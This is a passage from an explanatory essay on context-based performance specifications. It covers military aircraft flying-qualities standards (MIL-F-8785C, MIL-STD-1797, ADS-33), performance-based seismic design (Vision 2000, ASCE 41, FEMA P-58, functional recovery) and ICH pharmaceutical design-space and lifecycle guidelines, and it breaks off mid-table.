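Each envelope is a region of speed, altitude and load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. The operational envelope covers the conditions the missions require. The service envelope extends to limits set by the aircraft, such as the onset of stall warning or a safe margin from severe shaking. The permissible envelope contains all the conditions in which flight is possible and allowed. The pilot must be able to return from anywhere in it to the service envelope readily and safely, without exceptional skill, even after a failure.

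Some fighter pilots disliked the name "operational envelope" because it suggested that they had no need to fly outside it, and they found lower speeds and higher angles of attack useful in combat. Moorhouse and Woodcock looked for a better name but found none. They explain that the operational envelope is the region where the best flying qualities are normally required, which may be smaller than the region where pilots fight.

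### Levels and failure probabilities

The specification defines three levels of flying qualities, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, reproduces the definitions. At Level 1, flying qualities are clearly adequate for the flight phase. At Level 2, the pilot can still accomplish the mission, but with more work, less effectiveness or both. At Level 3, the pilot can control the aircraft safely, but the workload is excessive or the mission suffers badly. The pilot can still break off a Category A phase such as combat and complete a Category B or C phase such as landing.

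The envelope and the state of the aircraft determine the level required.

| Condition | Operational envelope | Service envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has failed | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Probability of falling to Level 2 after failures | Less than 1 in 100 per flight | No limit, because Level 2 is already acceptable |
| Probability of falling to Level 3 after failures | Less than 1 in 10,000 per flight | Less than 1 in 100 per flight |

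No failure, however unlikely, may make the aircraft worse than Level 3 unless the buyer has approved it as a "special failure state".

To check the probabilities, the contractor:

1. lists the failures that significantly affect flying qualities;
2. calculates how likely each one is during the longest operational mission;
3. finds the level that each failure leaves, assuming that it is present at the worst point in the envelope;
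4. adds up the probabilities of the failures that lead to Level 2, does the same for Level 3, and compares each total with its limit.

This is a risk budget, but the third step removes much of the averaging problem because a fault that matters only during landing counts in full, even if the aircraft spends nearly all its time in cruise.

The 1980 revision also accounted for the weather. When nothing has failed, the numerical Level 1 limits apply in the operational envelope from calm air to moderate turbulence. In moderate turbulence, pilots' rating of the aircraft may drop from "satisfactory" to "acceptable". In severe turbulence, the aircraft need only be controllable.

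Many users of the previous version, MIL-F-8785B, feared that so many combinations would multiply their costs. Moorhouse and Woodcock reproduce a 1971 account of a company that applied that version to a ground-attack aircraft design. Defining the normal states for every phase had looked monumental but was mostly bookkeeping, and the envelopes overlapped enough to keep their number manageable. The company also found failures it would otherwise have missed. However, its engineers had little confidence in their failure probabilities, because the published data on component reliability were inaccurate. They had also drawn large envelopes to make the design more competitive, and conceded that these might have to shrink once they worked out the cost of providing Level 1 throughout.

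Procurement officials later began to avoid using failure probabilities. They assumed that any reasonably likely failure would happen at the worst moment, and specified the level of flying qualities required afterwards. This approach is simpler and does not depend on poor reliability data. But someone still has to decide which failures are too remote to consider, so the method still relies on an unstated judgement of probability.

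### Damping during landing

After a gust or a pull on the stick, an aeroplane's nose may swing up and down for a few seconds while its speed stays nearly constant. Engineers call this the short-period response. Its damping ratio, *ζ*, describes how quickly the swings die out. If *ζ* is below 1, each swing is smaller than the previous one in the same direction by the factor

exp(−2π*ζ* / √(1 − *ζ*²)).

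If *ζ* is 1 or more, the nose returns without oscillating, and very high values make the response sluggish. The specification therefore sets both a minimum and a maximum. Landing belongs to Category C, which has these limits for every class of aircraft:

| Level | Minimum *ζ* | Maximum *ζ* | Swing left after one cycle at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.30 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 20% |
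| 3 | 0.15 | None | 39% |

For cruise, the minimums are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. These limits apply whether the pilot holds the stick still or releases it, and to oscillations of any size that might occur in service.

Suppose an aircraft has a damping ratio of 0.50 with its electronic pitch damper working and 0.22 without it. When the damper fails, the aircraft drops to Level 2 in cruise but to Level 3 in landing. If the damper fails on average once in 5,000 hours and the longest mission lasts 4 hours, the probability of failure per flight is 4/5,000, or 1 in 1,250. The limit for Level 3 is 1 in 10,000, so the probability from the damper alone is eight times the limit.

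The designer could fit a larger tail, which might raise the undamped ratio to 0.25, so that the failure leads only to Level 2 and uses 8% of the 1-in-100 allowance. Alternatively, the designer could add a second damper. The probability of losing both would then be about 1 in 1.6 million, if they fail independently. The specification permits either remedy because it limits only how the aircraft behaves and how often that behaviour deteriorates.

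### Where the thresholds came from

The limits rest largely on the opinions of test pilots, who rate aircraft on the Cooper–Harper scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The pilot first decides whether the aircraft is controllable, then whether it performs adequately with a tolerable workload, and then whether it is satisfactory without improvement. The answers narrow the rating to a few numbers, each with its own description. Ratings up to 3.5 correspond to Level 1, up to 6.5 to Level 2 and up to 9.5 to Level 3.

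Researchers collected many of the ratings in variable-stability aircraft, whose control systems can imitate how other designs respond. They changed one characteristic, had pilots fly a task such as an approach and landing, and drew boundaries where the ratings crossed 3.5 and 6.5. *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-8785B(ASG), Military Specification* (Chalk, Neal and colleagues, 1969) compiled the evidence for the previous version of the specification, and the 1980 revision kept many of that version's limits.

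Pilots' ratings of an aircraft can worsen steeply as the delay between the pilot's input and the aircraft's response increases. In landing trials of an otherwise good aircraft, a straight line fitted to the ratings rose by 35.5 points per second of delay. An extra tenth of a second therefore worsened the rating by about 3.6 points, enough to take an aircraft from a rating of 2 to the middle of Level 2. The specification limits the delay to 0.10 seconds for Level 1, 0.20 for Level 2 and 0.25 for Level 3.

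The data left more room for judgement on static stability. The previous version required aircraft to be statically stable even at Level 3, so that a small disturbance in speed or pitch would not keep growing. Moorhouse and Woodcock call this self-defeating, because once a designer obtained an exemption, no limit applied at all. The revision allows some instability at Level 3 if the disturbance takes at least 6 seconds to double. In flight trials, ratings stayed at about 5 to 6 until the doubling time fell below 6 seconds, and then worsened. Those trials put the Level 2 boundary much lower, at 2.5 seconds in light turbulence and 4.25 seconds in moderate turbulence. The revision uses the more cautious figure because research pilots concentrate on the task in a way that a tired crew may not, and because weapons added later could make an aircraft less stable.

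Pilots often disagreed, and the revision dealt with the scatter in several ways. It kept a minimum frequency for the short-period response at Level 3, which an earlier version had added to allow for uncertain data. It left the limits on slower oscillations unchanged because the evidence for changing them was too scattered. For side-mounted control sticks, where data were few, it set almost no numerical requirements and required the contractor to show that the forces were suitable.

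The flying qualities specification set requirements on the aircraft rather than on what a pilot could achieve with it. The Air Force Flight Test Center had found that scores for keeping a gunsight on a target varied too much for valid comparisons, and that pilots' ratings and comments were more useful. A required score would have made compliance depend on who was flying. Limits on damping and delay give more repeatable results, but they ensure good flying qualities only if the specified characteristics are the ones that matter to pilots.

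### Compliant aircraft that flew badly

The A-10 ground-attack aircraft appeared to meet the Category A requirements, and pilots rated it Level 1 when they attacked in a straight line. Its flying qualities were unsatisfactory in realistic attacks, in which pilots rolled towards the target at up to about 93 degrees per second, pulled 4.5 g and had about 2.3 seconds to aim. Fairly minor changes to the control system corrected the fault without changing the aircraft's shape.

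The list of flight phases already included ground attack, but the category was too broad, and its limits suited the average ground attack. Moorhouse and Woodcock suggest adding aggressive attack as a separate flight phase, which would require little more than a sketch of the manoeuvre. They warn that finding such a fault after an aircraft has flown can be very expensive. Similarly, the short-period limits for the F-15 provided an adequate baseline but did not ensure precise tracking.

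Checking each characteristic separately can also miss problems caused by combinations. Pilots may give a poor rating to an aircraft that combines a high short-period frequency, low damping and light stick forces, even though every value is within Level 1. An aircraft that is flyable with one Level 3 characteristic may be unflyable with two, and a single failure can degrade several characteristics at once. The revision therefore prohibits static instability alongside other Level 3 characteristics unless the contractor has shown that the combination is safe. For other combinations, meeting every limit is weaker evidence of good flying qualities than it seems, and pilots still need to fly the whole aircraft in the tasks it will perform.

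### Computer-controlled aircraft

Damping ratio and frequency describe an aeroplane that responds in the classical way, like a weight on a spring. By the 1970s, electronic control systems were adding filters and feedback that made the response more complicated. Engineers could still find a damping ratio in the equations, but it might have little to do with what the pilot felt.

The F-14's designers added a system to raise its low short-period frequency in the landing approach. At one stage of development, the system nominally raised the frequency, but it also introduced other motions, and the overall response hardly changed. Pilots who flew a simulation of the YF-17 in a variable-stability aircraft rated its pitch response poor to bad. The ratings became good only after engineers simplified the control system.

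The 1980 revision responded with equivalent systems. The contractor finds the classical aircraft whose response is closest to that of the real one, then applies the limits to the classical aircraft's values. For pitch, the model is

*q*/*F* = *K* e^(−*τs*) (*s* + 1/*T*) / (*s*² + 2*ζωs* + *ω*²),

where *q* is the rate at which the nose rises, *F* is the force on the stick and *s* represents frequency. *K* sets the strength of the response, *τ* is a delay, *T* governs how quickly the flight path follows the nose, and *ζ* and *ω* are the damping ratio and frequency. The procedure is:

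1. Calculate or measure the real aircraft's response at frequencies that pilots use, roughly 0.1 to 10 radians per second.
2. Adjust the values in the model to minimise the sum of the squared errors in strength, in decibels, plus about 0.02 times the squared errors in timing, in degrees of phase.
3. Compare *ζ* and *ω* with the existing tables and *τ* with the limits on delay.

This preserved decades of flight data, and the added delay term captured much of what the classical tables had missed. An aircraft with ideal damping but a delay of 0.15 seconds would now fail Level 1.

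The method also has a loophole, because several sets of values may fit almost equally well, particularly if the engineer lets *T* vary instead of fixing it at the value calculated from the airframe. Moorhouse and Woodcock ask whether someone could adjust the values until the aircraft complied, and whether the specification should limit the size of the mismatch. In their experience, different good fits usually predicted the same level. They recommend treating an aircraft as suspect if freeing *T* changes the results much, and they cite a suggestion by the engineer John Hodgkinson that an aircraft no model can fit probably flies badly. These warnings are useful but still leave the buyer to judge the fit, so the buyer and contractor should agree on the fitting procedure before either has seen the results.

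Hoh, Mitchell and colleagues (1982), in *Proposed MIL Standard and Handbook*, include an alternative based on bandwidth, which needs no fitted model. Bandwidth is roughly how quickly a pilot can correct errors without the corrections threatening to cause an oscillation. It is not enough on its own, because two configurations from earlier flight tests had similar bandwidths, 2.7 and 2.5 radians per second, yet the first had an average rating of 4.1 and the second was in Level 3. The proposal therefore pairs bandwidth with a measure of how sharply the lag grows at higher frequencies.

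### Pilot-induced oscillation

Lag is most dangerous when it leads to a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections sustain the motion. When the nose rises, the pilot pushes the stick forward, but the aircraft responds so late that the push adds to a downward swing. Each correction can make the next swing larger. Letting go of the stick may stop the oscillation, but few pilots will do that just above a runway.

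MIL-F-8785C permits no tendency towards such oscillations and supports this with a measurable limit. At every frequency above 1 radian per second, a fighter's pilot must have to apply at least a minimum stick force for each g of acceleration. For a one-handed stick at Level 1, the minimum is 14/(*n* − 1) pounds per g, where *n* is the aircraft's structural limit in g. This gives 2.3 pounds per g for a 7 g fighter. The response must also not change abruptly as the motions grow, unless the contractor can show that the change will not cause an oscillation. Such changes had led to oscillations in the T-38A, A-4D and YF-12.

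Moorhouse and Woodcock admit that no detailed specification could guarantee an aircraft free of oscillation. One difficulty is that a susceptible aircraft may not oscillate every time. Hoh and colleagues include records of two landings by the same aircraft configuration, both from an approach offset by 75 ft sideways and 50 ft in height, which the pilot had to correct. The first landing was free of oscillation, but the second ended in one at touchdown. A few good landings are therefore weak evidence that an aircraft is not susceptible. Even after 20 independent landings without an oscillation, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 14% on the oscillation rate. Deliberately demanding tasks, such as late corrections close to the ground, are a better way to find a susceptible aircraft.

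### MIL-STD-1797 and ADS-33

The A-10 needed requirements for its particular mission, and computer-controlled aircraft needed a choice of methods. In 1987 the Air Force addressed both needs in MIL-STD-1797, the successor to MIL-F-8785C. The standard gives the form of each requirement but leaves many of the values blank. A handbook suggests how to fill in the blanks and gives the reasons, the methods of verification and the lessons from past aircraft. Hoh and colleagues' draft of the handbook, about 900 pages long, offered both the equivalent-systems and bandwidth methods.

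Blanks in the specification let a buyer fit the limits to the mission, but also let a hurried buyer ask for too little. Short specifications already had a precedent in the YF-16 and YF-17 prototypes, whose single page of flying qualities requirements was only slightly more detailed than what the US Army wrote for the Wright Flyer in 1907. For the production F-16, the Air Force returned to MIL-F-8785B with some changes. The handbook's record of reasons is the best protection against weak requirements, because a reviewer can ask why a buyer departed from a suggested value.

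The helicopter specification needed a more thorough change. It dated from 1952 and was last updated in 1961. A helicopter pilot hovering near obstacles relies heavily on the view outside, so an aircraft that is easy to fly by day may be unmanageable at night. *Mission-Oriented Requirements for Updating MIL-H-8501* (Chalk and Radford, 1985) proposed dividing the contexts by what the pilot can see without aids.

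| Class | What the pilot cannot judge from the outside view | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nothing essential | Flight in clear conditions |
| II | Position and speed | Searching the open sea |
| III | Which way is up, or level | Landing on a ship in rough seas with no visible horizon |
| IV | Anything | Flight in fog, darkness or dust |

They expected a Class III helicopter to need more automatic stabilisation to reach Level 1, and a Class IV helicopter with one pilot to need some functions to be fully automatic. They dropped size and weight as categories, and sorted flight phases by how much manoeuvring and precision each requires. The existing data applied mainly to Class I, so they could draft requirements for that class but had to propose experiments for the others.

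ADS-33, the US Army standard that replaced the old helicopter specification, uses the same general idea. Pilots rate how well they can judge the helicopter's attitude and movement from everything available to them, including displays and night-vision equipment. These ratings place the conditions in one of three "usable cue environments". To reach Level 1 near the hover in the best environment, a helicopter can use a control system in which the stick sets how fast it pitches or rolls. In the middle one, the stick must set the angle of tilt, so the helicopter levels itself when the pilot centres it. In the worst, the stick must set speed over the ground, and the helicopter must hold its position when the pilot lets go. Because the environment depends on equipment as well as visibility, a better display can move the same helicopter on the same foggy night into an easier one.

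ADS-33 also requires pilots to fly mission-task elements, which are short standard manoeuvres such as a precise hover or a slalom, and to rate them on the Cooper–Harper scale. Each manoeuvre has stated tolerances for desired and adequate performance. The standard keeps numerical limits on the aircraft's response, which give designers targets before anything flies. The manoeuvres then test whether meeting those targets produced an aircraft that pilots can use. A test of this kind revealed the A-10's fault. Such tests bring back the variation among pilots that MIL-F-8785C was meant to avoid, so they need several pilots, and wide disagreement among them deserves investigation before the ratings are averaged.

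## Building performance in earthquakes

In earthquake engineering, the main context is the strength of the shaking, and the behaviour is the damage to the building. A performance objective states how much damage is acceptable at a given strength of shaking. For example, an office block may need extensive repairs after a rare earthquake but must not cause any deaths. In performance-based seismic design, engineers start with such objectives, predict the damage at each level of shaking, and revise the design until the predictions meet the objectives. Engineers cannot test a finished building in a severe earthquake the way test pilots can fly a new aircraft in the tasks it will perform, so the evidence that a building meets its objectives consists mostly of calculations.

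### What Northridge revealed

Traditional building codes prescribe strengths and construction details without predicting how much damage an earthquake will cause. *Development of Performance-Based Seismic Design Procedures* (Wood, 1997) contrasts public expectations with the stated purpose of US codes at the time, which was to prevent major failures and deaths, not to limit damage or keep buildings working.

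The magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994, killing 57 people and causing about $20 billion in direct losses, nearly three times as much as the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989. Poland's *Performance-Based Earthquake Design* describes the failures that alarmed engineers. An apartment block with a weak ground floor, which the code permitted, collapsed, and so did some new precast concrete parking garages. Within a year, inspectors had found fractured welds in more than 100 steel-framed buildings. Owners facing repair bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars were surprised to learn that their buildings had met the intent of the code because nobody had died or been seriously injured in them.

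The death toll is only limited evidence that the codes saved lives, although engineers took it as proof. The earthquake came at about 4:30 in the morning on a public holiday, when offices and garages were nearly empty. The evidence on cost is much stronger.

### The Vision 2000 matrix

In 1995, the Structural Engineers Association of California published *Vision 2000*, a framework that sets how much damage a building may suffer in each of four levels of earthquake. The committee knew how to design buildings that would survive the most severe earthquakes undamaged, but judged this uneconomical for most buildings. The framework therefore allows less damage to essential buildings, such as hospitals and fire stations, than to ordinary ones, and the least to safety-critical buildings, such as plants whose toxic contents could endanger a wide area.

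| Earthquake | Return period | Chance in 50 years | Ordinary building | Essential building | Safety-critical building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 43 years | 69% | Fully operational | Fully operational | Fully operational |
| Occasional | 72 years | 50% | Operational | Fully operational | Fully operational |
| Rare | 475 years | 10% | Life safety | Operational | Fully operational |
| Very rare | 970 years | 5% | Near collapse | Life safety | Operational |

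A fully operational building has negligible damage. An operational building has minor damage but keeps its essential functions. At the life safety level, damage is significant but the structure keeps a margin against collapse. At the near collapse level, that margin is almost gone.

The return period is the average time between episodes of shaking at least as strong as the stated level. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the return period. For the rare earthquake over 50 years, this gives

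1 − e^(−50/475) = 1 − e^(−0.105) ≈ 0.10.

A "475-year earthquake" has about a 10% chance of occurring during 50 years of a building's use, however long ago the last one was.

The matrix defines the contexts and the acceptable behaviour in each, but not the permitted variation. An engineer who promises life safety in a rare earthquake could mean that the building will probably provide it or almost certainly will.

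The committee also surveyed almost 200 buildings near instruments that had recorded strong shaking. It scored their structural and non-structural performance from 1 (collapse) to 10 (fully functional). According to Poland, designing to modern codes had little effect on average structural performance, and non-structural damage did not correlate with a building's age or design standard. But the survey concentrated on damaged buildings, so it would miss most of the benefit of modern codes if that benefit is mainly that more buildings escape damage. The survey is better evidence that damage predictions need to improve than that modern codes achieved little.

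### From a damage state to an acceptance check

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) turned these ideas into a standard, ASCE 41, for evaluating and strengthening existing buildings. Some engineers also use it to design new ones. ASCE (2023) aligned the latest edition with the US Geological Survey's model of earthquake hazard and updated the rules for steel and concrete. Seismosoft's software manual *Performance Requirements (ASCE)* lists the edition's four building performance levels as Operational, Immediate Occupancy, Life Safety and Collapse Prevention.

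*Performance-Based Engineering*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes the Life Safety performance level as it appeared in a forerunner of ASCE 41. At this level, in an office building with a steel moment frame, where rigid joints between beams and columns resist sideways forces, the columns and walls still carry the building's weight after an earthquake, and heavy fittings stay secured. People may have to stay out until repairs are complete, and the repairs may not be worth their cost.

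For the steel frame, this means yielding beams, some local buckling and a few fractured joints. Each floor typically shifts sideways relative to the one below by up to 2.5% of the storey height during the shaking (10 cm in a 4 m storey), and 1% (4 cm) remains afterwards. FEMA warns that these figures illustrate the damage and are not acceptance criteria.

The acceptance check applies to individual components. In the simplest procedure, the engineer calculates the force on each beam as if the steel never yielded, and accepts the beam if

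*Q* / (*m* · *κ* · *S*) ≤ 1.

*Q* is the calculated force and *S* is the beam's expected strength. The factor *m* allows for the beam's ability to bend beyond its yield point without failing, and is smaller for stricter performance levels. The factor *κ* is 1 if the engineer has good information about the building and lower otherwise. Suppose the calculated force is five times the beam's strength and *m* is 6. With good records, the result is 0.83 and the beam passes. If poor records reduce *κ* to 0.75, the result is 1.11 and the beam fails. The owner could then pay for an inspection that might raise *κ*, or strengthen the beam.

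More advanced procedures simulate the yielding and compare the rotation at each joint with a limit for the chosen performance level. Both kinds of procedure turn the objective of keeping people alive into a long list of checks on beams, columns and joints. Whether a building that passes them all meets the Life Safety level depends on the factors and limits, which come from laboratory tests and engineering judgement.

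### Whether new buildings pass

A new building that meets the design code should also pass ASCE 41 at the equivalent objective. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested this on 24 steel buildings that they designed to ASCE 7, the standard for new construction. The designs covered four framing systems, three heights (4, 8 and 16 storeys) and two methods of calculating the design forces. Each had to meet Life Safety in the design earthquake and Collapse Prevention in the stronger "maximum considered" earthquake.

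*The Long Road* (Speicher and Harris, 2021) reports detailed results for the six moment frames. The table shows the number of frames in which at least one type of component failed the Collapse Prevention check.

| Procedure | How it represents the earthquake | Frames that failed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear static | Fixed sideways forces, no yielding | 6 |
| Linear dynamic | Several modes of vibration, no yielding | 4 |
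| Nonlinear static | A steadily increasing push, with yielding | 3 |
| Nonlinear dynamic | 11 earthquake records, with yielding | 4 |

Three frames failed under every procedure and none passed all four. More frames failed under the nonlinear dynamic procedure, the most detailed of the four, than under the nonlinear static one. Engineers expect more detailed procedures to be less conservative, because simpler ones need a margin for what they leave out. The other framing systems showed similar trends. For frames with buckling-restrained braces, whose steel cores can yield in compression without buckling, *Assessment of First Generation Performance-Based Seismic Design Methods for New Steel Buildings* (Speicher and Harris, 2020) found that the nonlinear procedures were harsher on the braces than the linear ones.

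NIST simulated the collapse of the moment frames to find out whether the new buildings were too weak or ASCE 41 was too strict. The target in ASCE 7 is at most a 10% probability of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake. For one 8-storey frame, the researchers had to double the strength of the earthquake records before half of them caused collapse. After a correction for the character of the records, this margin was 3.22, and the required margin was 1.96. With the same assumptions about uncertainty, a margin of 3.22 implies a collapse probability of about 1.4%, yet this frame had failed Collapse Prevention under all four ASCE 41 procedures.

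The moment frames met the 10% target, so Speicher and Harris conclude that ASCE 41 was overly conservative. One cause was the choice of earthquake records, although better-matched records did not let every component pass. Another was the laboratory testing behind the limits, in which testers usually bend a component back and forth in growing cycles. A building close to collapse tends instead to lean further and further in one direction, and a component can often deform more under that kind of loading.

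This conclusion is limited because the collapse probabilities also come from computer models, and in 2021 NIST was still studying collapse in the other three framing systems. The failure counts may not apply to the 2023 edition of ASCE 41, because the assessments used the 2006 and 2013 editions and FEMA later submitted 35 proposed revisions for the 2023 edition.

The disagreement extends to concrete buildings. *Evaluating the Consistency between Prescriptive and Performance-Based Seismic Design Approaches* (Sattar, 2018) found that 4- and 8-storey concrete frames designed to ASCE 7 could miss the ASCE 41 objectives, depending on the procedure. *Assessment of a 12-story Code-Compliant Reinforced Concrete Special Moment Frame* (Buniya, Sattar and Barbosa, 2020) found that a new design exceeded the limits on permanent lean in two other performance-based guidelines.

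The verdict can therefore depend on the engineer's choice of procedure, so the building authority should approve that choice in advance, as with the fitting procedure for aircraft. Excessive strictness can also make owners pay for unnecessary strengthening or discourage them from strengthening at all.

### From damage levels to probable losses

Even a perfectly calibrated Life Safety level would not tell an owner how much the repairs might cost or how long the tenants would be out. FEMA's *Next-Generation Performance-Based Seismic Design Guidelines* (2006) set out a plan to replace the fixed levels with estimates of casualties, repair cost and time out of use. The plan also aimed to express uncertainty openly and to stop single components from deciding the result for a whole building. It led to FEMA P-58, a method first published in 2012, which works as follows:

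1. The engineer lists the building's structural parts, fittings and equipment, and estimates how many people are inside at different times.
2. An analysis predicts how far each storey will shift and how strongly each floor will shake, with a range of uncertainty.
3. A computer draws one possible outcome from that range and determines whether the building collapses.
4. If it stands, the computer draws a damage state for each component, then the resulting repair cost, repair time and casualties.
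5. The computer repeats the draws hundreds or thousands of times and reports how often each level of loss occurs.

The fourth step uses fragility curves, which give the probability of damage at each level of movement. A common form is

P(damage | *x*) = Φ(ln(*x*/*θ*) / *β*),

where *x* is the sideways shift as a share of storey height, *θ* is the shift at which half of such components suffer the damage, *β* describes how much they vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that for a partition wall *θ* is 1% and *β* is 0.4. The wall then has a 19% chance of damage at a shift of 0.7% and an 84% chance at 1.5%. A fixed limit of 1% would accept a shift of 0.99% and reject one of 1.01%, although the chances of damage are 49% and 51%.

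The 2006 plan describes three ways to state an objective in these terms, each with an example:

- **By intensity:** in 475-year shaking, repairs cost at most 20% of the building's replacement value, nobody dies or is seriously hurt, and the building is out of use for at most 30 days.
- **By scenario:** in a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the San Andreas fault, repairs cost at most 5%, nobody dies or is seriously hurt, and the building is out of use for at most a week.
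- **By time:** the chance of any death is below 2% in 50 years, repairs average at most 1% of replacement cost a year, and interruptions of more than a day occur on average once in 100 years.

The time-based form combines all possible earthquakes, so it has the same averaging problem as the delivery robot's overall miss rate. The sample limit of 1% a year is also loose, since it adds up to half the building's value over 50 years. An intensity-based objective avoids the averaging, but an engineer can't check its "nobody dies" requirement until it includes a probability.

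P-58 lets an owner specify the permitted variation in a building's performance, which the *Vision 2000* matrix did not. For example, an owner can ask for a 90% chance that repair costs stay below 20% of the building's value, and compare the cost of achieving this with the cost of a looser target. This requires many more assumptions. Some fragility curves rest on few tests or on expert judgement, so a precise-looking probability can be badly wrong.

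### Who chooses the damage

The law sets a minimum standard, and the owner may pay for more. Under FEMA's plan, the owner, designers and building officials choose the performance objectives together. They may consider the interests of tenants, lenders and insurers, but these groups often take no direct part, which leaves many of the people at risk out of the decision. A developer who plans to sell a building soon after completion saves money on a weaker design, while later owners and tenants bear any earthquake losses.

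Engineers have disagreed about whether to offer clients a choice of seismic performance. Poland recalls that some thought the predictions too uncertain to announce, and others feared ruinous lawsuits if a building did worse than promised. He replies to those who feared lawsuits that courts judge engineers against consensus standards such as ASCE 41. He wants engineers to state the expected performance of every project so that clients can invest wisely and communities can plan. The uncertainty is a good reason to state the predictions as probabilities instead of promises, but not to withhold them, because owners otherwise tend to assume that a building built to code will be usable after an earthquake.

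The labels can also mislead. Poland notes that some buildings met the life safety requirements of ASCE 31, an earlier evaluation standard, but failed the life safety objective in ASCE 41. FEMA's contractors consulted lenders, insurers, developers and regulators in 2002 and concluded that no single way of expressing performance would suit everyone. An owner may want to know the repair cost, while a hospital manager may want to know how many days the hospital would be without an operating theatre.

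Some legislators have tried to raise the minimum. The California Legislature's 2018 bill *Building codes* originally required an immediate occupancy standard for engineered buildings. Until the state adopted that standard, the bill required 1.5 times the existing strength and stiffness. A later version called for a working group on functional recovery. The case for a public minimum is strongest where closing a building harms people other than its owner, as when a damaged apartment block leaves hundreds of families without homes.

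### Rules on recovery time

Functional recovery means that a building regains its basic intended use within an acceptable time after an earthquake. In the notation of a context-based specification, the requirement is

P(recovery time > *t*\* | shaking) ≤ *ε*,

where *t*\* is the longest acceptable closure for that kind of building. Repairs are acceptable under such a rule if they are quick enough.

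Under this idea, codes would treat earthquakes more like other loads. According to slides from ASCE, buildings designed to ASCE 7 should stay serviceable under snow, wind and floor loads of a severity that occurs about once in 50 years, although wind may briefly disrupt the use of tall buildings more often. For ordinary buildings in rare earthquakes, the codes have been designed only to protect life.

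In 2018 Congress told NIST and FEMA to study earthquake recovery. HSToday's *New Report Charts Path Toward Superior Earthquake Recovery* describes their report as a call for a national consensus on recovery goals and timelines. The National Institute of Building Sciences noted that Congress had not specifically funded the report's recommendations. The work continued through the committee that updates the NEHRP Provisions, federally sponsored recommendations that US seismic standards draw on. In October 2024, NIST brought together 48 experts to review a draft matrix that links target recovery times to the services a community needs.

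A task committee had written the first functional recovery provisions by about the end of 2025. SEAOC's *Advances in Design for Improved Seismic Performance* describes them as a proposed non-mandatory appendix to the 2026 edition. According to a meeting notice from the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute, that edition should feed into the 2028 edition of ASCE 7 and then the 2030 International Building Code. Even then, the appendix would apply only where a state or city chose to require it. Engineers quoted in ENR's *Report to Congress Calls for Framework to Cut Post-Quake Recovery Time* urged local governments not to wait, because existing code provisions can shorten recovery.

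Recovery time is harder to predict than damage because much of it depends on conditions outside the building. After a large earthquake, thousands of owners need the same inspectors, contractors and replacement parts, and an undamaged hospital cannot work normally without water. A designer can reduce the damage and install a backup water supply, but cannot control how long the owner waits for repairs. The rules therefore need to state which delays count towards *t*\* and which outside services the designer may assume are working. Otherwise, two engineers could give very different recovery times for the same building.

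## Drug manufacturing and medical modelling

Medicine has two well-developed versions of the method. Drug manufacturers define a region of material properties and process settings that gives acceptable quality, and regulators let them operate anywhere within it. Medical device developers who rely on computer models state which decision each model will support, and that use determines how much evidence the model needs.

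### The design space

The first version comes from ICH's *Pharmaceutical Development* (2009), usually called Q8(R2). ICH is the international body through which drug regulators, including those of the EU, Japan and the US, agree on technical guidelines with industry. The guideline defines a design space as the combinations of material properties and process settings that have been "demonstrated to provide assurance of quality". A manufacturer typically develops one as follows:

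1. Identify the critical quality attributes, which are properties that must stay within limits, such as a tablet's purity or how fast it dissolves.
2. Use a risk assessment to choose the materials and settings most likely to affect them.
3. Vary these inputs together in planned experiments, and fit equations that predict each attribute.
4. Map the region in which the predicted attributes meet their limits.
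5. Propose the region to the regulator, which assesses and approves it.

Moving within the approved region does not count as a change, but moving outside it does and normally starts a regulatory procedure. Under the traditional approach, the process stays fixed and the manufacturer relies mainly on testing the finished product.

The guideline's main example has two parameters of granulation, the step that binds powder into grains that a machine then presses into tablets. It doesn't name the parameters or give their units. More than 80% of the drug must dissolve in the test. The guideline draws the design space in two ways.

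| Design space | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Curved region, with parameter 1 at 46 | 46 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Curved region, with parameter 2 at 0.8 | 43 to 54 | 0.8 |
| Rectangle | 44 to 53 | 0 to 1.1 |

In the curved region, the acceptable range of each parameter depends on the value of the other. A batch made at 46 and 1.3 is inside the curved region but outside the rectangle. A manufacturer that had registered only the rectangle would need a regulatory change to use those settings, even though the equation predicts good tablets. The advantage of the rectangle is that operators can check each parameter separately.

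The rectangle is safe because it was drawn to fit inside the curve. Ranges found by varying one parameter at a time may not fit inside it when combined. The two single-parameter ranges in the table combine into a larger rectangle, from 43 to 54 and from 0 to 1.5, but neither range shows what happens at 54 and 1.5 together. ICH therefore states that a combination of such ranges is not a design space. In another ICH example, the effect of drying temperature on an impurity depends on how moist the granules were at the start, so no single temperature limit suits every batch.

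With several quality attributes, the design space is the overlap of their separate regions. ICH shows this for dissolution and friability, the tendency of tablets to crumble. A design space can also depend on time. In a drying example, the granules must end at 1–2% moisture, and their moisture must stay between an upper and a lower curve throughout drying. Drying too slowly creates impurities and drying too fast wears the particles down, so two batches with the same final moisture could differ in quality.

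Manufacturers run most of the experiments in small equipment, so they have to justify applying the results to a full-sized plant. ICH suggests describing the region by quantities that don't depend on scale. For a product that stirring can damage, this could be the shear rate in the liquid instead of the speed of the stirrer. The guideline does not require manufacturers to find the "edge of failure", where quality becomes unacceptable. If they don't, a reviewer may not know how close the approved boundary is to that point.

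### Changes that need approval

Manufacturers also make changes that a design space may not cover, such as replacing equipment, switching suppliers and revising tests. ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), known as Q12, sorts such changes by risk. The manufacturer proposes a list of "established conditions", the legally binding details needed to assure quality, and the regulator approves it. Changing an established condition requires a submission to the regulator. The rest of the application is supporting information, which the manufacturer can change under its own quality system.

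The annexes to Q12 use four reporting categories, and ICH matches the first three to existing regional procedures.

| Category | What the manufacturer does | EU name |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Waits for the regulator's consent | Type II |
| Notification, moderate risk | Informs the regulator within a set period before or after the change | Type IB |
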